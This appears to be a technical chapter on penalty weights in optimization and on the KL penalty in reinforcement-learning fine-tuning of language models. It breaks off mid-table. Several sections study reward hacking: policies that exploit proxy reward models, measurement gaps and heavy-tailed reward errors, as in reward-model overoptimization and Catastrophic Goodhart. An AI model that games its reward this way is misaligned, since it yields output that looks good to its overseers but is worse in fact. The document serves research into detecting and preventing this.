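The turning point follows from the same calculation as Runarsson and Yao's critical penalty coefficient. A policy that always gives response i has a divergence of −log qᵢ, which is 0.01 for the common response and 4.61 for the rare one. Switching from the common response to the rare one adds 1 unit of reward and 4.6 units of divergence, so the two responses are equally likely at β = 1/4.6, or about 0.22. The policy shifts gradually as β changes because it can mix the two responses, whereas an evolutionary ranking reverses all at once at its critical coefficient.

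As with r and λ, the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. GRPO changes that scale from prompt to prompt, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt. The reward gap between correct and incorrect responses becomes 3.0 if one response in a group of eight is correct, and 2.0 if four are. The same β is therefore about a third weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt.

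### Why training usually stops short of that policy

Suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of the rare response, by following the gradient. The reward pushes the log-odds up with strength p(1 − p), where p is the response's current probability. The penalty pushes them back with strength βs·p(1 − p), where s is the distance they have moved from the reference. At the start s is zero, so the penalty has no effect, whatever the value of β. The two pushes balance only at s = 1/β, where the policy matches the one the formula gives.

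With no penalty and a learning rate of 0.1, the rare response reaches 7% after about 900 steps, 60% after 1,100 and 99.6% after 3,400. Stopping at the right step could therefore produce any of the three penalized policies in the table without using β. A run with β = 0.1 reaches 7% after about 970 steps, and if it stops there, it has the policy that the formula assigns to β = 0.5. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves all these step counts.

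The coefficient, the learning rate and the number of steps thus partly substitute for one another, and developers use them that way. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to move through simulated rooms. When they started from a stronger model that they wanted to preserve, they left β at 0.01 and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten.

The substitution is less exact when there are more than two responses. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 10% and 1%. The formula keeps their ratio at 10 to 1 for any positive β. Gradient training without a penalty samples the more likely response ten times as often and reinforces it ten times as fast, so the ratio widens. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in mathematics training, where frequent correct solutions get most of the reinforcement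 and rare ones become less likely.

The weight's effect also depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed. Kaddour's method always uses the latest policy as the reference, so each round multiplies the odds again. With a weight of 0.5, the rare response goes from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%, if training reaches its target each time. The weight then affects the speed of training more than the final policy. Resetting a frozen reference now and then has the same effect, but more slowly. This probably helps explain why Kaddour found that a wide range of weights worked well. On a task of reversing short sequences, with standardized scores, weights from 0.25 to 2 all reached 1% error within 141 steps, and a weight of 4 took 260.

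### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

If β only determined where training ends, a developer could drop it and stop training early instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known test of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judgment with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained language models to maximize the proxy scores.

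The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data.

The shape of this curve determines how much improvement is lost by stopping at the wrong point. At twice the best divergence, the policy keeps about 92% of the peak improvement. At four times it keeps 61%, and at about 7.4 times it keeps none. Stopping too soon loses less, since a quarter of the best divergence still gives 85%. This tolerance for errors in divergence does not carry over to β. In the two-response example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the divergence at the optimum 27-fold.

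Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for most of these experiments. In one set they varied it, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. It only made the gold score level off sooner, which they compared to early stopping. By their measure the penalty was slightly harmful, because it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

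They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. They used PPO, which limits each update and so restrained the policy even in the runs without a KL penalty. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The same formula fit the results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve.

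Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared nine training methods on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaging five runs of each. They trained against one reward model and evaluated with another, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. The evaluator's score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value with PPO, at a divergence of 27, and at 1.27 above with GRPO, at a divergence of 39. At those points the training reward had risen by 2.35 and 2.80, about twice as much.

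Three of the other methods, all of which alter the reward, peaked at almost the same divergence, between 32 and 34, but their gains were 0.79, 0.94 and 1.43. Divergence therefore does not determine quality when the reward changes. This is compatible with the findings of Gao and colleagues, who held the reward fixed and varied only the penalty. None of the runs by Wang and colleagues had a KL penalty in its loss, so they do not test the comparison with early stopping. They do suggest that correcting the reward can improve quality at a given divergence, which adjusting β could not do in the 2022 experiment.

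### Small coefficients in mathematics training

Recent ablations, experiments that remove or vary one component, mostly use verifiable rewards. *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in two stages. The model first writes several drafts. The program then adds the best draft to the prompt and trains the model on its attempts to improve it. The main reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

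The average score over six benchmarks was 69.87% at β = 0, 70.23% at 0.0001, 69.31% at 0.001 and 69.91% at 0.01. These scores show no trend and differ by less than one percentage point. For comparison, raising the number of sampled responses per problem from four to eight improved the score by two points. The training was short, with only one pass through the problems.

Xu and colleagues tested three values with a different algorithm, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily than it rewards right ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics on 7,500 problems. These are its success rates on a single attempt:

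| Benchmark | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

Here the score falls on every benchmark as β rises, by 0.9 to 1.6 points in total. The agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five scores in each column come from the same trained model, so one slightly better training run at β = 0 could produce the whole pattern. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems that the model solved at least once differed by less than a point across the three settings.

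The formula for the optimal policy may explain why such changes matter so little. With a reward gap of 1, a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The optimal policy then solves nearly every problem that the reference can solve at all, so lowering β further would barely improve it. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty has a somewhat different gradient, so the number is only a guide. Still, it implies that both ablations tested only weak penalties, so they don't show that a β of 0.1 or 0.5 would be equally harmless.

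### Where a weaker penalty does damage

Kaddour's experiments include a case in which removing the KL term ruined training. The models were small transformers, trained from scratch to output a transformed version of a short sequence of tokens. They received a reward only if the entire output was correct. The baseline was GRPO with a β of 0.04. These are its final error rates, averaged over the task's variants:

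The error was 30.6% with the KL term and more than 87% without it. The variants differ in sequence length. At 7 tokens, the error was 14.5% with the term and 66.6% without it. At 9 and 10 tokens, the models trained without it learned almost nothing.

Most language-model training uses a KL penalty to preserve earlier training. Kaddour's models had no earlier training to preserve, so this penalty instead kept the policy close to the version that had produced the current batch of outputs. The program used each batch for several updates, and the penalty stopped the policy from drifting away from the data it was learning from. Another algorithm in the same paper, which has no such restraint, ended one test with 2.0% error when it used each batch once and 48.3% when it used each batch four times.

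Early in training, about 90% of the groups of outputs contained no correct output. All rewards in such a group are equal, so only the KL term contributes to the policy update. In a further experiment, Kaddour excluded all groups with equal rewards, and GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. A coefficient that is tiny compared with the reward gap can therefore still matter on prompts where there is no gap.

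Li and colleagues found that GRPO training with a frozen reference policy made their agent worse at its task. The agent sees a target image and must move through a simulated home until its own view matches. A 9-billion-parameter model that had learned from expert demonstrations with written explanations succeeded on 24.8% of 500 test tasks. They then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding it for matching the expert's action at a single step. Success fell to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. The share of its stops that were in the wrong place rose from 2.4% to 10.9% with β = 0.05 and to 23.5% with β = 0.01.

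With 500 tasks, the sampling error on each success rate is about 1.5 points, so the difference between 15.0% and 9.4% is unlikely to be due to which tasks were sampled. Variation between training runs might explain some of it, since each coefficient has only one result.

This reward is only a proxy for finishing the task, even though a program can check it exactly. At β = 0.01, the model matched the expert on 72% of single steps but rarely finished the task. Li and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up over about 30 decisions, and to training that covered only situations along the expert's route. The model never learned to recover from a mistake. A stronger penalty limited the damage by keeping the policy closer to one that worked better.

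### Why some developers drop the term, and the case for keeping it

Both mathematics studies use β = 0 in their main experiments. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose it because a penalty brought marginal gains and training is simpler without one. A KL penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model and computing its probabilities for every sampled token.

Xu and colleagues set β = 0 partly because it gave their best scores. They argue that an algorithm dominated by penalties for wrong answers depends less on a KL term, because those penalties remove bad solutions without concentrating the policy on a few good ones. Verifiable rewards also weaken the original reason for the KL penalty. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as responses move away from its training data, but a correct final answer stays correct however far the policy has moved.

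The main argument for keeping the KL term is that it affects qualities of a response that the correctness check doesn't measure. If all correct answers earn the same reward, an objective with β = 0 gives the same score to a clear solution and a garbled one that ends in the right number, and so does benchmark accuracy. With any positive β, the optimal policy produces equally rewarded responses in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

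The small coefficients in use are probably not enough to secure this benefit. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, the original model solved 96.7% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. After GRPO training with β = 0.005, the figure was 94.7%. Without a penalty, it was 96.6% after training with their own algorithm and 92.3% with a simpler one. The algorithms differ in more than the penalty, but a small β did not prevent the loss, and one algorithm largely avoided it without a penalty.

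Long training is another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of updates. They did not test whether a KL penalty would have prevented the decline, so stopping earlier may work just as well.

With a learned reward model, a KL penalty has one possible advantage over a stopping time. Responses improve quickly on prompts where good ones are already common and slowly where they are rare. A single stopping time ends training on all prompts at once, whereas the penalty lets the policy settle at a different point for each prompt. Gao and colleagues found no resulting gain in the gold score, so this advantage remains theoretical. It also depends on the reward model's errors, since rare but enormous errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective.

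### When the value of β matters

A rough way to judge how much β matters is to multiply it by the change in a response's log-odds since the start of training and compare the result with the reward gap. If the log-odds have changed by 10 and the gap is 1, a β of 0.001 offsets 1% of the gap and a β of 0.05 offsets half of it. Early in a run, or at a very low learning rate, the change is small and a wide range of coefficients gives nearly the same policy. In a long run, the policy can change enough for the coefficient to determine the final result. Prompts with tied rewards are an exception, because the reward provides no signal to oppose the penalty.

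A policy can change without changing its measured performance. On the mathematics benchmarks, the reward and the test are both based on correct answers, so moving further from the reference did little harm over the training lengths tested. With a learned reward model, moving away from the reference improves performance up to a point and then reduces it, and the best coefficient depends on where that point lies. On the viewpoint task, the model ended below its starting level with both coefficients.

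Tuning β further would have been a poor way to improve results on that task. Li and colleagues did better by rewarding whole episodes instead of single steps. They kept β at 0.01, but with a stronger starting model and the lower learning rate, success rose slightly, from 50.8% to 51.4%. The same kind of reward raised success from 0% to 26.2% when training started from a model with no demonstrations.

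## How optimizers exploit a penalty

An optimizer can earn an excellent penalized score with a solution that its designer would reject. Sometimes the penalty weight is so low that violating the constraint improves the score even after the penalty. Sometimes the program measures the violation imprecisely, and the optimizer exploits the gap between the measured and real violation. And sometimes the objective rewards the wrong thing, so a solution can be bad without violating any constraint. Raising the weight helps only in the first case.

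### When breaking the constraint pays

The standard test problem g04 has five variables and a lowest feasible value of −30,665.539. At the end of the 1990s, the best value on record from an evolutionary algorithm was −30,664.5. Homaifar, Lai and Qi had published a solution close to the true minimum in 1994, using a genetic algorithm with static penalties, but it did not count as the record because, as Runarsson and Yao point out, it violated two constraints.

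Very small violations can produce such a result. At the optimum of g04, two constraints are active, meaning they have no slack. Their Lagrange multipliers, calculated from the problem's formulas, are about 403 and 809. Loosening both limits by 0.001 therefore lowers the minimum by about 1.2, more than the gap between the old record and the true optimum. In a table that lists only objective values, an algorithm no better than the record holder could appear to have solved the problem.

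A quadratic penalty makes this outcome likely. The minimum of the penalized objective violates each active constraint by that constraint's multiplier divided by twice the penalty weight, so keeping the larger violation down to 0.001 would require a weight of about 400,000. An absolute-value penalty would need a weight only slightly above 809. Homaifar, Lai and Qi squared their violations, so the two constraints that failed were probably the two active ones.

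The drone in the experiments by Chemingui and colleagues did the same thing on a larger scale, accumulating 13 times its permitted cost when the multiplier was capped at 2. The minimum penalty rule carries a related risk, since an optimizer can score better by violating the constraint if the required weight is even slightly underestimated.

This kind of exploitation is easy to detect when the constraints can be computed exactly. Runarsson and Yao based their statistics on feasible solutions only, so no violation could improve a reported result. In principle, the remedy is to raise the weight or use a penalty that becomes exact at a finite weight.

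### Tolerances on equality constraints

In the same experiments, one of Runarsson and Yao's runs scored better than the true optimum on problem g05, which has three equality constraints. A random search almost never satisfies an equality exactly, so they replaced each condition h(x) = 0 with |h(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a very small tolerance. Their best run reached 5126.497, although the lowest value possible when the equalities hold exactly is 5126.498. They attribute the difference to the tolerance.

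The multipliers for the three constraints are about 4.4, 4.1 and 5.5, so a tolerance of 0.0001 on each lowers the minimum by about 0.0014. That accounts for the whole difference after rounding. A tolerance ten times larger would lower the minimum by 0.014.

No penalty weight r would have prevented this, because the measured violation inside the tolerance is zero, and so the penalty is too. The gain is harmless here because it is tiny and has a known upper limit. It affected only the best result, and the average over 30 runs was 5128.811, well above the optimum. But the gain does complicate comparisons between algorithms, since a looser tolerance permits a lower score. Runarsson and Yao note that Michalewicz's 1995 comparison used a looser tolerance than they did.

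### Limits on average cost

The gap between the measured and the real violation can be much larger in constrained reinforcement learning, where the limit usually applies only to the average cost. Under a limit of 20, three episodes with zero cost can offset a fourth with a cost of 80.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) measured how unevenly costs can be distributed. In its Car Goal task, a simulated car starts from a random position and must reach a goal close to an unsafe region. The car incurs a cost for each time step it spends in that region. The table gives the cost per episode for several methods, all built on the TRPO algorithm or closely related to it.

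| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Limit on the worst episodes | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

PID-Lagrangian, a refined form of dual ascent, had a lower mean cost than the ordinary Lagrangian method. But one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more, which is worse than the corresponding figure for the unconstrained agent.

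Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of the unconstrained agent, which they round to 20 in the companion task with a simpler robot. In Car Goal, that average was 19.88, so the unconstrained agent already met the limit and little pushed a Lagrangian method's multiplier up. The figures show how much harm an average limit permits, but not that the policy learned to take advantage of it. They also include episodes from unfinished policies, because the data was recorded during training.

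Their double-pendulum task, designed so that reducing the safety cost makes the main task harder, gives better evidence of exploitation. Two methods with a limit on average cost learned to concentrate on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but some episodes were about as unsafe as those of an unconstrained agent. This is a sensible way to maximize return under an average limit, because the policy uses the permitted cost where it gains the most.

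A higher multiplier would lower the average cost without changing how the policy distributes it. Sootla and colleagues instead gave every episode its own budget. Their method gives the policy the unspent fraction of the budget as an additional input, and replaces the normal score with a fixed bad one once the budget runs out. In Car Goal, this eliminated costs at the 99th percentile with a small loss of return. The method still requires choosing the size of the bad score. On the double pendulum, values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers than a value of 100, though the differences were small.

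### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The KL penalty has its own measurement problem, because training programs estimate the divergence from samples. Practitioners use three estimates, which John Schulman described in a blog post. Here α is again the current policy's probability for a sample divided by the reference policy's:

- k1 = log α
- k2 = ½ (log α)²
- k3 = log α + 1/α − 1

In the earlier example, the reference policy chooses a good and a bad response equally often, while the current policy chooses the good one 90% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.37.

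| Sampled response | Probability | α | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Only k2 is biased. k3 usually has lower variance than k1 when the two policies are close, so it would be the best choice for just reporting the divergence. But training uses the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence can give a biased estimate of that gradient.

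### Why the gradient goes wrong

The policy affects the divergence by determining both how often each response is sampled and what its log-ratio is. Directly differentiating an estimate of the divergence captures only the effect on the log-ratio, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the random sampling of responses.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences for each estimate, which the two-response example illustrates. Suppose training adjusts the log-odds of the good response. Per unit increase in these log-odds, the good response's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.1 and the bad response's falls at a rate of 0.9. The true gradient of the divergence is 0.20.

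Differentiating k1 gives the derivative of log π, where π is the current policy's probability for the sampled response. The reference probability is a constant, so it drops out and the gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy. The good response contributes 0.1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one −0.9 with probability 0.1, so the average is zero. This holds for any policy because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. Adding β times k1 to the loss therefore adds zero to the gradient on average, and β controls only the amount of random noise.

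Differentiating k3 gives the derivative of log π multiplied by 1 − 1/α. This product is 0.04 for the good response and 3.6 for the bad one, for an average of 0.40, twice the true gradient. That average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the current policy's. k2 has the correct gradient of 0.20, although it is the only estimate with the wrong value.

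Programs can also subtract the estimate from the reward. They then treat it as a fixed number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with large penalties less likely. This changes which estimates work, as the average gradients in the example show:

| Estimate | Differentiated as part of the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
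| k3 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Subtracting k1 from the reward is correct, but subtracting k3 gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The bad response is already much rarer than under the reference policy, yet its k3 penalty is 2.39, compared with 0.14 for the good response, so training makes it rarer still and its penalty grows. The penalty therefore moves the policy further from the reference instead of keeping it close, and a larger β strengthens this effect.

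k3 produces a working penalty when it is used in the loss, but the same β leads to a different policy than it would under the intended penalty. In the earlier example, a response has a reference probability of 1% and a reward 1 higher than the alternative. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the intended penalty gives this response a probability of 99.6%. With k3 in the loss, the reward raises the response's current probability, p, with strength p(1 − p), and the penalty lowers it with strength β(p − 0.01). The two balance at about 90%. At β = 0.01, the worse response keeps a probability of about 1% under k3, compared with around 10⁻⁴² under the intended penalty. A coefficient that works well in one program is therefore a poor guide for another that computes the penalty differently.

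### Training runs with faulty penalties

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a small problem with 100 possible responses, where the only goal was to bring a policy closer to its reference. With k1 as the loss, the divergence increased over time, probably because random updates made the policy drift. With k3, it decreased, but more slowly than with the correct gradient.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. With k1 in the loss, the model reached less reward at a given divergence than with the other methods, whatever the value of β. k3 and the correct gradient produced similar results at β = 0.001. In these runs the policy stayed close to its reference, and at such short distances the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal. When an 8-billion-parameter model instead had to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it,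 the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3, each in both the loss and the reward, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With k1 in the loss, training the larger model was unstable at three of four values of β. The stable runs with k1 in the loss performed similarly to training without a KL term, as expected when the average gradient is zero. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed for both models at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1. The paper attributes this to the bias and variance of the gradient. The reversed sign in the two-response example shows how damaging the bias can be.

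The two remaining combinations were stable. k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss, the form GRPO popularized. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for the smaller model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems. For the larger model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These comparisons used the same β for both combinations, which does not make the penalties equally strong. Since performance fell as β rose, part of the advantage may come from a penalty that was weaker in practice.

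Researchers disagree about whether using k3 in the loss is an error. Tang and Munos call it a bug, while others consider the reversed divergence a legitimate design. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports results that give the second view some support. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The divergence was computed exactly for the most likely tokens and estimated for the rest, so that its gradient was correct in either direction. Average accuracy was 36.4% with the usual direction and 42.3% with the reversed one. Adding a term that encourages variety raised accuracy with the usual direction to 42.5%. The reversed divergence may therefore help by keeping responses varied, which a developer can also do by adding such a term.

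A second dispute, over long responses, is whether the loss should include each token's effect on later divergence. Each token affects which tokens follow, but most programs compute a separate loss for each token and ignore this effect. In Tang and Munos's imitation task, including the effect reduced the divergence faster. *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends leaving it out when training models to reason, because including it penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows. Its evidence includes a method with a whole-response penalty that scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. This compares complete training methods, so the penalty may not explain the entire gap.

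*EMA Policy Gradient* also shows how to repair an estimate so that both its value and its gradient are correct. The simplest version treats k1 as a constant when differentiating and multiplies it by a ratio that always equals 1 but has the same derivative as log π. This leaves the reported divergence unchanged and restores β's intended effect.

### A faulty program or an exploited one

When a program differentiates k1, there is no effective penalty, so the policy can drift without exploiting a loophole. Only the reward and random noise move it. A developer who sees the divergence rise might conclude that β is too small and raise it, which would only add noise. A simple check is to train with several values of β, including zero. If changing β doesn't affect the divergence, the fault is probably in the code.

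On g05 and the double pendulum, by contrast, the programs worked as intended. Each optimizer found a solution that satisfied the constraint as written, so the remedy is to write a stricter constraint.

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), Ou, Han and colleagues report a run that seems to combine the two problems. They trained a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens in any order, to solve small Sudoku puzzles. With k1 in the loss, the reward rose at first, fluctuated violently and then fell to zero. Meanwhile, the estimated KL divergence dropped well below zero, although a true KL divergence cannot be negative.

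Ou and colleagues blame the lack of anything holding the policy near the reference. That explains the drift but does not fully explain the negative estimate, since k1 is correct on average when the samples are fresh and the probabilities are exact. Their training met neither condition, because a diffusion model provides only an approximate lower bound on the log-probability of a response, and the program used each batch of responses for eight updates.

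Reusing a batch probably mattered, because the average gradient of k1 is zero only if the responses come from the current policy. After the first update, they come from a slightly older one, and the program can reduce k1 by making those responses less likely. Each such step moves the policy further from the one that produced the batch, and the loss can keep falling indefinitely. If this is what happened, the optimizer was exploiting a measurement that a correct program would not have used.

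Both alternatives did better, but with k3 the reward stayed low. The k3 estimate and its gradient also had occasional extreme spikes, because k3 contains 1/α, which can become enormous for a whole response. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. A better estimate was not enough by itself, however. When Ou and colleagues replaced k3 with k2 in an older method that handles each token separately, accuracy remained between about 19% and 26%, compared with more than 80% for their own method.

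### A reward that is wrong near the reference

Even when the program computes the KL divergence perfectly and the policy stays very close to the reference, the policy can go wrong if the proxy reward has rare but very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some conditions the average proxy reward can then grow without limit while the true benefit stays the same. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

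The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, for example in proportion to 1/t³. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

The proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were. The responses above the threshold then contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

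(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(t)),

where P(t) is the probability that the reference policy exceeds t. The first factor shrinks as t grows. The logarithm grows, because high rewards are rare, but for a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore falls toward zero while the gain remains at least about c.

The table shows this construction with c = 10 for a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and a light tail, P(t) = e⁻ᵗ. In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more.

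| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining an extra 10 units of reward always adds about 10 units of divergence. With the heavy tail, the added divergence becomes negligible, so no value of β can make the penalty outweigh the gain. The formula for the optimal policy also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite at every β.

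Kwa and colleagues extend the result from abstract distributions to language models, using the fact that a model builds a response by adding tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They also prove that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy's average V approaches the reference policy's as the divergence between them approaches zero. Under the conditions of both results, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and almost no real improvement. Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference but, on rare occasions, produces a response that the reward model vastly overrates.

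The same weakness affects some alternatives to the usual penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed measuring divergence over the situations an agent visits instead of over its actions, and Kwa and colleagues note that their own argument also covers that version. They also analyze a procedure that uses no KL penalty and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors again eliminate the benefit as the threshold rises.

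### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the heavy-tailed example, the reference policy exceeds a reward of 10,000 about once in a trillion responses. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy produces, so it is very unlikely to find such high-reward responses by chance, although it might approach them through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing in training, and the true value could then grow too.

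They consider it more dangerous to hold the divergence at a fixed level. In their informal model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average proxy reward is large, more extreme exploits add more reward than good ordinary responses do. The policy can then offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall. They did not test this argument about incentives by training a model.

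Strictly speaking, a language model's reward cannot be heavy-tailed, because a token limit makes the set of possible responses finite, so the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to very large values.

They prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail if V and X are not independent. They give a case in which V is normally distributed and the reward model errs only on responses with V between −1 and 1. If those errors vary more widely than V, almost all of the highest proxy rewards go to these mediocre responses, so the average true value cannot rise much above 1, however strict the selection. This happens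 even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V.

This probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined, and light-tailed, independent errors should not produce such a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to have features people dislike.

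### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a chat model, which more closely resemble the text in training. The smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for the chat model's text. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

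Random sampling reveals little about events that occur once in a billion times, so the search for high-scoring sequences also used a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. The chat model would almost never produce it, since its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The penalty would far outweigh that gain under any ordinary β.

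The evidence about these two models is reassuring but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The experiments also measured the proxy reward U, not the error X. A light-tailed U normally implies light-tailed errors, but it does not show that the errors are independent of quality, and the encouraging theorem requires both conditions.

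Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail, so an optimizer can no longer gain unlimited proxy reward at negligible divergence. But the bound can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its developers cap the reward, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one. A bounded reward can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to heavy tails, as it was for the agent that Li and colleagues trained to match an expert's individual steps.

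## Penalty schedules fixed in advance

The useful range of penalty weights changes during an evolutionary run, so a weight that suits the first generations may not suit the last. A dynamic penalty varies the weight on a schedule that is meant to follow this change and that the user fixes before the run starts.

### Raising the weight with the generation number

In 1994, Joines and Houck proposed a weight that grows with the generation number g. Coello Coello gives their rule as

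r = (C g)ᵃ,

where C is 0.5 and the exponent a is 1 or 2. The weight is therefore g/2 or its square. The penalty is almost negligible at first, then puts more and more pressure on the population to become feasible. Joines and Houck took the idea from the growing weights of classical penalty methods and from simulated annealing, a search method that often accepts worse solutions early on and rarely does so later.

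The rule has few settings, but its effect depends on the length of the run, so a user who extends a run to get a better answer also ends it with a much heavier penalty. After 1,750 generations, the weight is 875 under the linear version and about 766,000 under the squared one. After 5,000 generations, the weights are 2,500 and 6.25 million.

Kazarlis and Petridis avoided this by using g/G, the fraction of the run completed. According to Coello Coello, they tried linear, quadratic, cubic, quartic, exponential and stepwise growth on two industrial problems, cutting stock material with little waste and scheduling power plants. Quadratic growth, (g/G)², worked best overall. Because (g/G)² only runs from 0 to 1, they had to multiply it by a constant, which they set to 1,000 without explaining why. The user therefore still has to choose the weight that the penalty reaches at the end of the run.

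On four engineering problems, by contrast, Crossley and Williams got the best overall results when the penalty grew linearly and poor results when it grew quadratically.

### A schedule based on temperature

Michalewicz and Attia, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Constrained Problems*, raised the penalty weight in stages. The weight is 1/(2τ), where τ is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls by a factor of ten after each stage. τ usually stops at one millionth, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 500,000 over seven stages. In each stage, a genetic algorithm runs until it converges, usually for about 1,000 generations, and the next stage starts from copies of the best point found. This is the classical sequence of penalized problems, solved with a genetic algorithm instead of a gradient method. The penalty covers only nonlinear constraints, because the algorithm's genetic operators never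 violate linear ones.

Their worked example is to minimize x₁x₂² subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

| Stage | Weight | Best point | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No penalty | (−1.5, −1.5) | 2.5 |
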